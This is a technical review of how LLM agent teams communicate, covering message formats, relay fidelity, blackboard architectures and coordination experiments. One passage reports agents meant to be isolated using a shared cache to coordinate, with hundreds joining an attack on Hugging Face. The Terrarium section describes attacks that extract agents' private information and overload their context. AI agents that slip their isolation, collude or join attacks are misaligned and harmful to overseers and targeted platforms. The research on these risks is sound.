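The second row includes failures that aren't due to bad messages. Its largest type, at 13.2 percent of all failures, is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning. The two types closest to Chu and Shen's second and third requirements, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for less than 3 percent. That figure may be too low, because someone reading a trace can more easily see that an agent repeated itself than see what it left out. MAST also classifies failures by what agents did, not by the format they used,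 so we can't tell from its shares whether structured messages would have prevented them.

Cemri and colleagues report benchmark results for six open-source multi-agent systems running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of their test tasks. People wrongly cite this range as the share of multi-agent systems that fail, sometimes as a figure for systems in production. The six systems were given different tests, so their failure rates can't be used to rank them, and the models are now old.

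The mix of failures also depends on who runs the agents. MAST's traces come from teams with a common orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these teams with agents that act for different people and keep their own private information. Three of MAST's failure types don't arise among these separately owned agents, because they require a shared process. One of them, repeating steps, was the most common type in MAST, at 15.7 percent. Other failures occur only between separately owned agents, because they require separate owners, private information or separate machines.

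## Does a fixed message format make communication more reliable?

A fixed format might prevent some of these failures, because an ordinary program can reject a report that lacks required fields. Studies of how formats affect agents' performance have reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Natural Language*, found that agents using compact formats did about as well as agents writing ordinary prose, with far fewer tokens. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON.

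Chen and colleagues' main result concerns formats that agents choose themselves rather than a fixed format. They split documents between two agents, which had to communicate to answer a question, and encouraged them to pick whatever format suited the task. The agents dropped the pleasantries and wrote short messages with "@" before the recipient's name and labels such as "ContextCheck" to mark the purpose. In six comparisons where GPT-4 spoke first, the agents used 9.4 to 72.7 percent fewer tokens than with prose, and their answers were as good or better. When the weaker GPT-3.5 spoke first, the answers were generally about as good as with prose or slightly worse.

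Chen and colleagues also tested fixed formats: a cut-down version of KQML and a JSON equivalent. These are the results for two GPT-4 agents on HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and on Narrative QA, where each agent had half of a book. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the answer matches a reference answer.

| Format | HotpotQA tokens | HotpotQA score | Narrative QA tokens | Narrative QA score |
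|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 145 | 0.69 | 241 | 0.43 |
| Chosen by the agents | 115 | 0.76 | 142 | 0.43 |
| KQML | 314 | 0.76 | 343 | 0.28 |
| JSON | 346 | 0.71 | 385 | 0.22 |

The fixed formats used more tokens than prose on both tasks and did much worse on the books task. The 72.7 percent saving is therefore evidence for brevity and does not support using schemas.

### Does JSON make a model reason worse?

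Tam and colleagues tested single models, with no messages between agents. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared prose answers with two kinds of JSON request. One only asked for JSON, and the other also specified a schema with a field for the reasoning and a field for the answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Prose | JSON | JSON with a schema |
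|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Asking for JSON clearly hurt only LLaMA, while adding the schema hurt three of the four models. Broken JSON probably explains more of Claude's sharp drop than bad arithmetic does, since Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60 percent of its JSON answers to these problems. Parsing errors can't explain GPT-3.5's drop, because it made almost none.

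The order of the fields explains some of the losses. A language model writes from left to right, so written reasoning can improve an answer only if it comes first. In another task, which required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field every time it used JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON.

Most models lost almost no performance when they answered in prose first and then converted the answer to the required format, although the conversion sometimes introduced errors with LLaMA. JSON mode also did well on classification, where the answer must come from a fixed list. It considerably improved Gemini's score on one medical diagnosis task.

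In November 2024, Kurt's *Say What You Mean* reran three of the reasoning tasks with LLaMA 3 8B and found no loss. Kurt works at .txt, which specialises in forcing model output into a given structure, so he had an interest in the result. But anyone can check his main objection. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or a schema, or even mentioning JSON.

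Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the model the required format, with the reasoning first. With this prompt, enforcing the structure raised the score from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 on the last-letter task, and from 41 to 44 on a task that involves tracking swapped objects. These gains are small. Four points on the 150-question last-letter test is about six more correct answers. Both last-letter scores come from the same JSON prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing JSON and doesn't directly compare JSON with prose.

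Another of Kurt's checks is more relevant to communication between agents. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to find the final answer in each response. Kurt instead searched one set of LLaMA's recorded prose answers with a simple pattern based on the wording the prompt had asked for, which gave a score of 35 percent. The score rose to 61 percent when he added patterns for variations such as "e-S-S-E", because the first pattern had missed many correct answers. A language model receiving these answers would probably have understood them.

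Later evidence is mixed. A blog post, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, reports that Gemini did about as well overall with structured outputs as with prose. However, when the schema was in the model's configuration but not in the prompt, Gemini scored 86.18 percent on the swapped-objects task, compared with 97.15 percent for prose. Johnson, Pain and West found in 2025 that models used tools better through natural-language interfaces than through structured schemas.

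In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and enforcing the format only after that. This seems a sensible response to both Tam and Kurt, because the format doesn't constrain the reasoning and a program can still read the result.

### Copying a message six times

An agent in a relay, unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, has to restate somebody else's information without losing any of it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Sicheng Zeng tested how message format affects this. Each relay started with a short brief of twelve facts about a task, such as a software migration, including who was responsible, the deadline and what was forbidden. Six agents in turn restated the whole brief, each seeing only the previous agent's message.

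The relays used five formats. Here is how each might express one fact from the handoff about Priya's database:

```
Free prose:     Priya is looking after the migration.
Careful prose:  Priya owns the database migration.
JSON:           "people": {"migration_owner": "Priya"}
Triples:        migration | owner | Priya
Key-value:      migration_owner: Priya
```

Agents writing careful prose were told to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The JSON messages always had the same six top-level fields, such as "people" and "prohibitions", while the key-value lines had no fixed set of keys. At each step, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the latest message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

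With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Careful prose kept 100 percent using 143 tokens per message, and JSON kept 99.8 percent using 194. Zeng also counted the model's hidden reasoning, which averaged 139 tokens for a careful prose message and 574 for a JSON message. One sentence of instruction therefore preserved the facts as well as a schema did, with about 63 percent fewer tokens in total.

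These relays avoided the collapse in Ao and colleagues' five-agent chain because every agent was told to pass on everything. Requiring each agent to also identify the most urgent part of the brief before restating it increased the tokens generated by 24 to 53 percent, but changed the share of facts that survived by less than two percentage points.

Zeng repeated the test with a much weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The next table uses a second measure, the percentage of facts that a program could still find word for word:

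| Format | After the first handoff | After the sixth | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 94.7 | 81.5 | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0 | 64.5 | 18.5 |
| Key-value | 72.5 | 59.3 | 13.2 |

The weak model lost many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few after that. The question-based measure shows the same pattern, with a larger final lead for careful prose (6.3 points), though the uncertainty range includes no difference. If each format kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake careful prose after nine or ten handoffs, but Zeng points out that this is an extrapolation.

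JSON's fixed fields are a more likely explanation for its stability than structure alone, because triples are also structured and drifted about as much as free prose. The fields may have helped by giving each fact a definite place, which showed the next agent where to put it. But Zeng tested only one fixed schema, and models are trained on a great deal of JSON, which could also explain its stability.

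About 99 percent of the weak model's messages were valid JSON, but many facts were missing or wrong, which a syntax check would not detect.

### Preserving an error

Zeng also tested whether a mistake persists through later messages. After the third handoff in the weak model's relays, a program replaced the name of the person responsible for the task with another plausible name. The relays then continued in two versions, one with the correct name and one with the wrong name. The wrong name survived to the sixth message in 83 to 100 percent of relays, depending on the format, and in 97 percent of those using JSON. The correct name survived about as often, in 86 to 100 percent of relays.

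A faithful channel should preserve whatever it receives, including any errors. Correcting an error requires some redundancy, meaning extra information that conflicts with the error. Suppose the planner gives the deadline as "Friday 12 December 2026". That date is a Saturday, so a program can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the mistake is in the weekday or the date. To correct it, the program would need another clue, such as the number of days left.

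The briefs contained no clue to the right name, so no agent could have restored it from the message alone, whatever the format. Catching the wrong name would have required checking it against something outside the message, such as a list of who owns which task. The experiment therefore can't show whether JSON makes it easier to fix errors that do leave clues.

The wrong name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts in any format. However, the name was an isolated detail. A wrong deadline might have led agents to change other dates that depended on it.

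### Twenty-five agents on a network

Agents often have to act on a message as well as copy it. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) tested this in *CypherMAS* with a routing puzzle. Each of 25 agents has a coded message and a decoder that works only on another agent's message. Each agent knows who has the decoder it needs, but can write only to its neighbours on the network. So the coded text has to pass from agent to agent until it reaches the agent with the decoder, and the decoded text has to travel back.

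In strict mode, an agent fills in typed fields. If Bob wants Alice to pass his text toward Carol, he sends something like this:

```
to:      Alice
type:    forward
text:    xq7 Lm 2v
owner:   Bob
target:  Carol
```

In free mode, Bob still names Alice as the recipient in a separate field but writes the rest as prose. He might ask her to get the text to Carol, have Carol decode it and send him the result.

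One might expect this task to favour strict mode, because the agents must copy meaningless strings exactly and follow a known procedure. But free text raised the average success rate for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for four. The success rate is the share of agents that recovered their own message, averaged over three runs in each of these examples:

| Model | Network | Strict | Free |
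|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Chain | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ring | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Star | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Gemma4-31B | Ring | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Star | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three runs and the results varied a lot between them. The difference for Qwen3.8-27B is large compared with that variation, but the one for Gemma is less certain. Kostromin and colleagues ran four models ten times each and got success rates similar to those from three runs. For example, on the star, where all messages go through one central agent, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.97 in strict mode and 0.78 in free mode.

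The seven-to-four count also slightly overstates how decisive the result is. Two of the four models that did worse with free text were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which almost always failed in both modes. They couldn't send several messages in one turn, so they answered one request and dropped the others.

In strict mode, 36 percent of the agents running Qwen3.8-27B on the chain failed because the decoded text got lost on its way back to them. A strict request has no field asking for the result to be returned, so the agents along the route had to remember this from their general instructions. In the free-text example that Kostromin and colleagues give, the request itself asks for the answer back. This could partly explain why typed fields made routing harder for a capable model, although the researchers didn't test it. If so, a better schema might help as much as prose does.

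Neither mode consistently used fewer messages. On the chain, GLM-5.2 sent an average of 1,248 messages in strict mode and 573 in free mode, while Qwen3.6-27B sent 549 and 1,156. The chain needs at least 624 messages for every agent to succeed. Strict mode made failures easier to diagnose. Each message had typed fields, so a program could identify 45 percent of GLM-5.2's strict messages as duplicates without a language model interpreting them.

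### Instructions have to suit the format

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, studied software that automatically improves agents' instructions by trying them out, looking at the failures and rewriting them. They conclude that this helps more when agents use structured messages. Their results also show where each format started. These are average scores on HotpotQA and a set of programming problems, across four ways of organising a team:

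| Message format | Original instructions | Improved by MAS-GEPA | Improved by MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Prose in labelled slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON-style record | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original instructions, agents did worst with the most structured format, a JSON-style record. After MAS-GEPA, one of the two improvement programs, they still did slightly better with free prose. After MAS-MIPRO, the other program, they scored 2.8 points higher with JSON, but almost two thirds of that lead came from a single combination of task and team, where the JSON score rose from 28 to 48.

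In one of the four arrangements, the agents worked separately and voted on the answer without exchanging messages. Before any improvement, they still scored 28 on HotpotQA with free prose and 22 with the JSON-style record. Communication can't have caused this difference. It may be noise, or the format may have affected how well each agent did its own work, as Tam and colleagues found.

All the agents used one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and Bai and Shi turned off its separate reasoning mode. Any written reasoning therefore had to appear in the model's visible output, where a rigid format is most likely to interfere. The improvement after rewriting fits Kurt's complaint that people often test a format with instructions that don't suit it.

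### Model strength, distance and the reader

Much of the disagreement arises because these experiments gave models different tasks. Tam and colleagues mostly measured how well a model solves a problem while writing in a format, and letting the model reason first avoids most of the loss in performance. Zeng measured how well a model copies a finished message. A strong model does this well in any format, so the main difference is cost. A weak model loses facts when it first converts the message to JSON, but the fixed fields protect the rest in later handoffs. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the first record and weaker ones relay it, but hasn't tested this.

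A model that copies facts accurately may still handle messages poorly, however. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strong model in Zeng's relays, kept 99.8 percent of the facts in JSON, but agents running it on the *CypherMAS* ring recovered only 69 percent of their messages in strict mode. The ring task includes steps, such as deciding where to send each message next, that a forward-only relay doesn't require.

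The number of agents a message passes through matters less if software forwards the original text unchanged, whether it is prose or JSON. Agents in the relays rewrote every message because the experiment required it, but a real system can often avoid this. If there are three agents between the planner and the migration agent, they can add their own comments without retyping the ban on billing.

The choice of format depends mainly on what will read the message. If the migration agent runs on a strong model and gets the handoff directly, careful prose is probably enough for it to understand the task. But the program that blocks changes to the billing table still needs the restriction in a field. Kurt's test shows how easily a program can miss a correct answer when the wording varies slightly.

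## How well do blackboards work when language models write on them?

LbMAS, which Han and Zhang modelled on classical blackboards, largely avoids the problem of ordinary programs misreading prose, because nearly everything that reads its board is a language model.

### LbMAS beside Hearsay-II

LbMAS first has a language model read the question and describe several experts who might help. The software uses each description as the instructions for an agent and randomly assigns that agent one of two models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. Five other agents are available for every question: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider.

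To pick the agents for a round, the control unit reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent. The chosen agents act in turn, so an agent late in the round also reads what the earlier ones have just written. Suppose the question is whether Priya's billing table can move at one o'clock. The work might go like this:

1. The planner splits the question in two: is the backup good, and will anyone be using the table? One expert writes that the backup passed its check at noon. Another writes that it is still running.
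2. The conflict-resolver names those two experts. They discuss the matter in a private part of the board, and each posts a new message. The noon check turns out to have covered only the customer table.
3. The cleaner deletes the outdated messages, and the decider answers that billing can't move yet.

The decider ends the run once it judges that the board has enough information for an answer. Otherwise, the software ends it after four rounds, collects an answer from every agent and picks the one most similar to the others.

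| Part of LbMAS | Closest part of Hearsay-II | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit | Scheduler | A model reads the board, where the scheduler calculated priorities |
| Experts | Knowledge sources | They are new for each question and have no trigger conditions |
| Critic | RPOL, which rated hypotheses | It writes objections, not numbers |
| Conflict-resolver | None | Rival hypotheses used to stay on the board until evidence ruled them out |
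| Cleaner | STOP, which discarded weak rivals | It judges messages by reading them, not by their ratings |
| Decider | STOP, which also ended the search | It can end the run in any round |

The loss of trigger conditions matters most. The conflict-resolver, for example, acts only if the control unit picks it, so a contradiction can go unresolved because the control unit didn't detect it.

The cleaner also risks deleting messages that only seem useless, as Corkill warned. It might have deleted Hearsay-II's "are any", for example. In Han and Zhang's tests, however, deleting messages did no visible harm. When the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, though the smallest drop amounts to a single question.

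### A small lead over one model

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. ChatEval, in which agents debate, was the best of the other multi-agent systems in their main comparison. The single models reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with separate columns for GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems):

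| | Average of six | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS | 81.68 | 54.04 | 72.80 |
| ChatEval | 80.56 | 51.26 | 70.20 |
| Qwen alone | 80.09 | 44.94 | 76.40 |
| Llama alone | 74.60 | 35.35 | 62.20 |

The paper reports an average gain of 4.33 points over single models, but that figure compares LbMAS with the average of Qwen and Llama. LbMAS leads Qwen alone by 1.59 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond. On the other five benchmarks, LbMAS averages 87.2 and Qwen 87.1.

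The loss on MATH probably comes from giving some of the work to Llama. When every agent ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6 percent, slightly above Qwen alone. When every agent ran on Llama, it scored 58.4 percent, below Llama alone. The shared board didn't make up for Llama's weaker mathematics and seems to have lowered its score.

Han and Zhang also scored the vote without the decider and got almost the same average (81.65). They take this as a sign that the agents had usually reached a consensus. That fits MMLU, where all the agents agreed on 89.8 percent of questions. But the agents all agreed on only 52.5 percent of GPQA-Diamond questions and 29.4 percent of MATH problems. The decider may have sided with the majority while other agents still disagreed.

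More discussion didn't reliably help either. Raising the limit from four rounds to eight improved the MATH score by about two points but lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by three.

On the 500 MATH problems, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens, or about 9,400 per problem, and ChatEval used 5.5 million. MultiPersona, another debate system, used 2.2 million but solved fewer problems (65.8 percent). There is no token count for Qwen alone, the comparison a developer would most want, since Qwen alone did better on these problems.

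The control unit in LbMAS saves tokens but hardly affects accuracy. Without it, the agents decided for themselves whether to respond to the board and used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens, while accuracy changed by about half a point at most. Hearsay-II's scheduler, by contrast, also reduced errors, possibly because Hearsay-II had to search through hundreds of rival guesses, whereas any agent in LbMAS could attempt the whole question.

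### Volunteers for posted requests

Salemi and colleagues use a board to find out which agent has the right information, not to build up an answer. Their system answers questions that require calculations on data files, without being told which files to use. It sorts the files into groups, by default using only their names, and each group has its own helper agent that studies it in advance. Another helper can search the web.

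The main agent's request describes the data it needs, perhaps with likely column names. If a helper volunteers, it replies with the relevant files, instructions for loading them and a sample of the data. The main agent then writes a program to calculate the answer. In Smith's contract net, the manager chose among the bidders before any work began, whereas here every willing helper does the work and the main agent decides which replies to use.

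The closest comparison is a version with the same kinds of agents in which the main agent assigned tasks to helpers by name. These are average scores, in percent, over three benchmarks:

| Model | Main agent assigns | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

Volunteering helped with all four models. The reported gains of 13 to 57 percent over the best alternative are relative, with the 57 percent being a rise from 5.0 to 7.9. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a simpler method that retrieved five likely files did as well as assigning tasks. Putting all the files into one prompt did worst with every model.

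Volunteering helped on one question about patients' ages and a particular protein score, which were in two different spreadsheets. The volunteer version found both and got the correct answer, 60. The other version used a more general protein measure from a third spreadsheet and answered 74.

With volunteers, the Gemini 2.5 Pro system's overall score for picking the right files rose from 0.513 to 0.561 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on legal data fell from 0.450 to 0.304.

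Salemi and colleagues argue that volunteering helps more as the collection of files grows. In astronomy, which had the largest collection (1,556 files), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from a low 8.47 to 17.95. The paper reports this as a 211 percent improvement, but the increase between those scores is 112 percent, which is still large.

The main agent may also have done better because it heard from more helpers. In one example, three of the eight replied, which gave it more information than an agent that consulted only one. The same difference in information complicated the relay experiments. None of the alternatives tested had a coordinator send every request to every helper, so the gain may come from asking everyone rather than from letting helpers decline. The volunteer version cost about 1.8 times as much per question but took about as long, because the helpers worked in parallel.

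### Agents that didn't know they were sharing

In both of these systems, the developers built the agents to use the board. The agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* didn't know that they had company. Each run had four agents and a store of named values. Two agents had unrelated arithmetic problems. The other two each had half of a calculation, as in this example:

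```
Agent 0:  C_B = sum of the digits of 861298.  Answer = C_A times C_B.
Agent 2:  C_A = sum of the digits of 659838.  Answer = C_A times C_B.
```

In one run with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 could work out that `C_B` is 34 but could not calculate `C_A`. All four agents listed the store and found it empty. Agent 0 then saved 34 under `C_B`, and agent 2 saved 39 under `C_A`. When they listed the store again, each saw the name it needed and read the value. Both submitted the correct answer, 1326.

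Most models did not do this so reliably. The table counts the runs in which any agent read a value another agent had written, and those in which both halves of the pair submitted the right answer:

| Model | Used another agent's entry | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
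| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Two controls confirm that the agents' joint successes depended on the shared store. Removing it reduced GPT-5 nano's joint successes from 15 to none. In a later experiment, the researchers kept the instructions and commands the same but secretly gave each agent a private store, and GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 to none. When a second researcher independently rebuilt that experiment, joint successes fell from 47 to none.

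The models at the bottom of the table could use an entry if they found one. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48. They usually failed because their partner hadn't written anything. GPT-6 Astra needed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, its agents used another agent's entry in only one of 50 runs, because none of them listed the store again after their partner had written to it.

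GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote to the private store as often as to the shared one, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves rather than leaving messages. A developer who wants agents to share findings can't assume that they will post what others need or look for others' posts at the right time.

The store also let agents overwrite one another's entries. In the run described above, the two agents with unrelated problems both saved their results as `eighth_term`, so the second value replaced the first. When agent 1 read its entry back, it got 77 instead of the 52 it had written. It recognised the error and submitted its own answer.

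In the second researcher's version with different instructions, such collisions looked like coordination. GPT-5 nano's agents appeared to use one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs. But in 61 of the 76 readings involved, an agent was reading a name it had used itself, after another agent had overwritten the value. The agents often chose generic names such as `calc` and `temp`. Entries had no author field, so an agent couldn't tell its own value from a replacement. The two agents in a pair never both got the answer right. The study recommends logging who wrote what and giving each agent a separate area where developers don't intend sharing.

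The study followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared software cache as a message board. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on it, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers may therefore create a blackboard without meaning to.

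### Private information and disruption

A shared board also gives a hostile or compromised agent access to the rest of the team. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a blackboard system for studying such risks in simulated tasks. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 mini agents, each with private preferences, arranged meetings. The researchers tested whether an attacker could extract private information, stop the agents from working or worsen their decisions.

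The first two attacks always succeeded. Agents revealed information about others despite instructions to keep it private, and an attacker overloaded the agents' working context in all 30 runs. Attempts to worsen the schedule had much less effect. The team scored 81.8 out of 100 without an attack and 79.1 under the most damaging one, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. One hostile agent lowered the score by only 0.1 points, although Nakamura and colleagues write that one is enough to misalign the whole system.

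These experiments didn't compare blackboards with direct messages, so they don't show that blackboards are more dangerous. Terrarium uses a blackboard partly because a central record makes the agents' communication easier to inspect. It also allows several boards with different members, so developers don't have to show everything to every agent. Separate boards limit what a compromised agent can read and how much irrelevant text the others have to process.

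### Locks, leads and repositories

Developers of large agent teams have faced ordinary problems, such as deciding which agent does what. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) described a lead agent that delegated searches to helpers. Anthropic warned that such teams were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding.

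By January 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had tried to coordinate coding agents through a shared file. The agents had equal roles and used the file to see what others were doing and choose their own work. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time, but Cursor reported that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents ended up doing about as much work as two or three would have done without waiting for locks.

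The developers then let agents read the file freely but rejected a change if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the hard problems, and the agents avoided them in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor eventually separated the roles. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The shared file had supplied a store but no control component, and better locking couldn't supply one.

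A team without a leader can work if the tasks are separate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). They shared a code repository managed by Git, which tracks changes and detects conflicting ones. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Claiming a task this way resembles removing it from a Linda tuple space.

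The method worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of Linux and the agents' compiler for the remaining files. The agents still used the same shared repository, but they could now claim different files and find different bugs.

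Shared stores can also encourage agents to keep responding to one another. In its 2026 guide to coordination patterns, Anthropic describes a loop in which one agent posts a finding, another follows it up and the first responds again, so they use tokens without getting closer to an answer. Locks don't prevent this. Anthropic recommends a time limit, a rule that stops work after several rounds without new findings, or an agent assigned to decide when to stop. It considers shared state suitable for research in which agents build on one another's discoveries, but advises starting with a lead agent and helpers for most uses.

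Teams become harder to coordinate when their members work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food order, much as the instruction to check the store again had helped GPT-6 Astra.

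The largest of these teams combined a shared store with a leader. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two projects at Anthropic to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts at the first project failed because agents lost track of what others had done. The developers moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that links each unproved statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on instead of reading everyone's notes. Each statement also had its own file, which kept agents from editing the same file.

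The second project replaced Prove2Me with a general-purpose database and Git. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database could handle many agents writing at once, and each agent had its own branch of the code. The agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project. They had some help from the earlier work, including 47 smaller results already proved.

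Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. The agents could write whatever they liked in their notes but had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A misleading note could waste a helper's time, but a grader checked each proof the agents submitted.

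## What does checking every entry before it is stored add?

Lean could check the proofs in Anthropic's project, but no program can directly verify the truth of most entries on a shared board. A program can still check an entry's form and whether the agent that wrote it had permission to do so. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. Its agents, called workers, don't message one another. They propose small edits to a shared JSON record, and ordinary code, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each one.

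A language model called the Architect runs once, at the start, to write the schema for the record, choose the workers and list the fields each may read. It also gives each worker a write contract, a rule stating which parts of the record that worker may change. Further rules restore the exact triggers of classical blackboards by specifying which changes wake which workers. For example, a new claim might wake a verifier.

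The kernel checks the Architect's plan against a schema that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand. This check catches a permission for a field that doesn't exist, but not a permission that is a bad idea. If the Architect let the migration agent declare the backup verified, the kernel would enforce that permission too.

### Five conditions for an edit

The kernel tries each edit on a temporary copy of the record. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

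```
S'      =  Apply(S, Δ)
Accept  =  Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W) ∧ (S' ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(S') ∧ Inv(S, Δ, S')
```

Here `S` is the current record, `Δ` is the edit, `S'` is the copy after the edit and `W` is the worker's write contract. All five conditions must hold:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Syntax(Δ) | The edit is well formed and uses only allowed operations |
| Auth(Δ, W) | The worker may change every field that the edit touches |
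| S' ≠ ⊥ | The kernel could apply the edit (⊥ means that it failed) |
| Valid(S') | The resulting record fits the schema |
| Inv(S, Δ, S') | The change respects the task's other rules, called invariants |

Priya's migration might have this record:

```
{
  "backup":    { "status": "running" },
  "customers": { "status": "moving" },
  "billing":   { "status": "waiting" }
}
```

The backup agent may change the backup's status, and the migration agent may change the status of the two tables. One invariant is that billing must stay at "waiting" until the backup is "verified". Now suppose that the agents propose three edits:

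| Worker | Proposed edit | Kernel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Migration agent | Set customers to "moved" after moving the table | Accepts it |
| Migration agent | Set backup to "verified" | Rejects it, because the worker lacks permission |
| Backup agent | Set backup to "verified", although the file is empty | Accepts it |

The third edit is false but meets every condition, so the kernel accepts it. The edit also disables the protection for billing. When the migration agent next sets billing to "moving", the kernel accepts that edit too, because the backup is marked "verified". The record preserves the false value just as it would a true one, much as the relays preserved a wrong name.

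The log would at least help Priya find the source. It records which worker made each accepted edit, which event triggered the edit, and a fingerprint of the information the worker received. The kernel also logs each rejected edit with the reason for its rejection, but rejected edits never enter the record.

### Results in a simulated household

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. They compared it with Flock, a blackboard framework, and LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out a workflow as a graph. Each system played 126 games five times, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and all three used the same model, Qwen-plus.

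| System | Attempts solved, of 630 | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

Tokens per success is the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. Multiplying it by the success rate gives about 38,500 tokens per attempt for PatchBoard and about 39,500 for Flock. PatchBoard therefore uses fewer tokens per success almost entirely because it succeeds more often.

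The baselines make it hard to tell how much of the lead comes from checking edits. Zhang and colleagues configured all three systems themselves. Their Flock team had a planner and an executor, while PatchBoard also had a verifier that checked actions and could request a repair. In the paper's example run, the verifier, a language model, caught a worker trying to put the apple on the table before walking over to it. The extra agent may account for some of the 23-point lead over Flock, although LangGraph's team included a critic and still did worst. The paper also reports no result for a single agent, so it doesn't show that the task needed a team.

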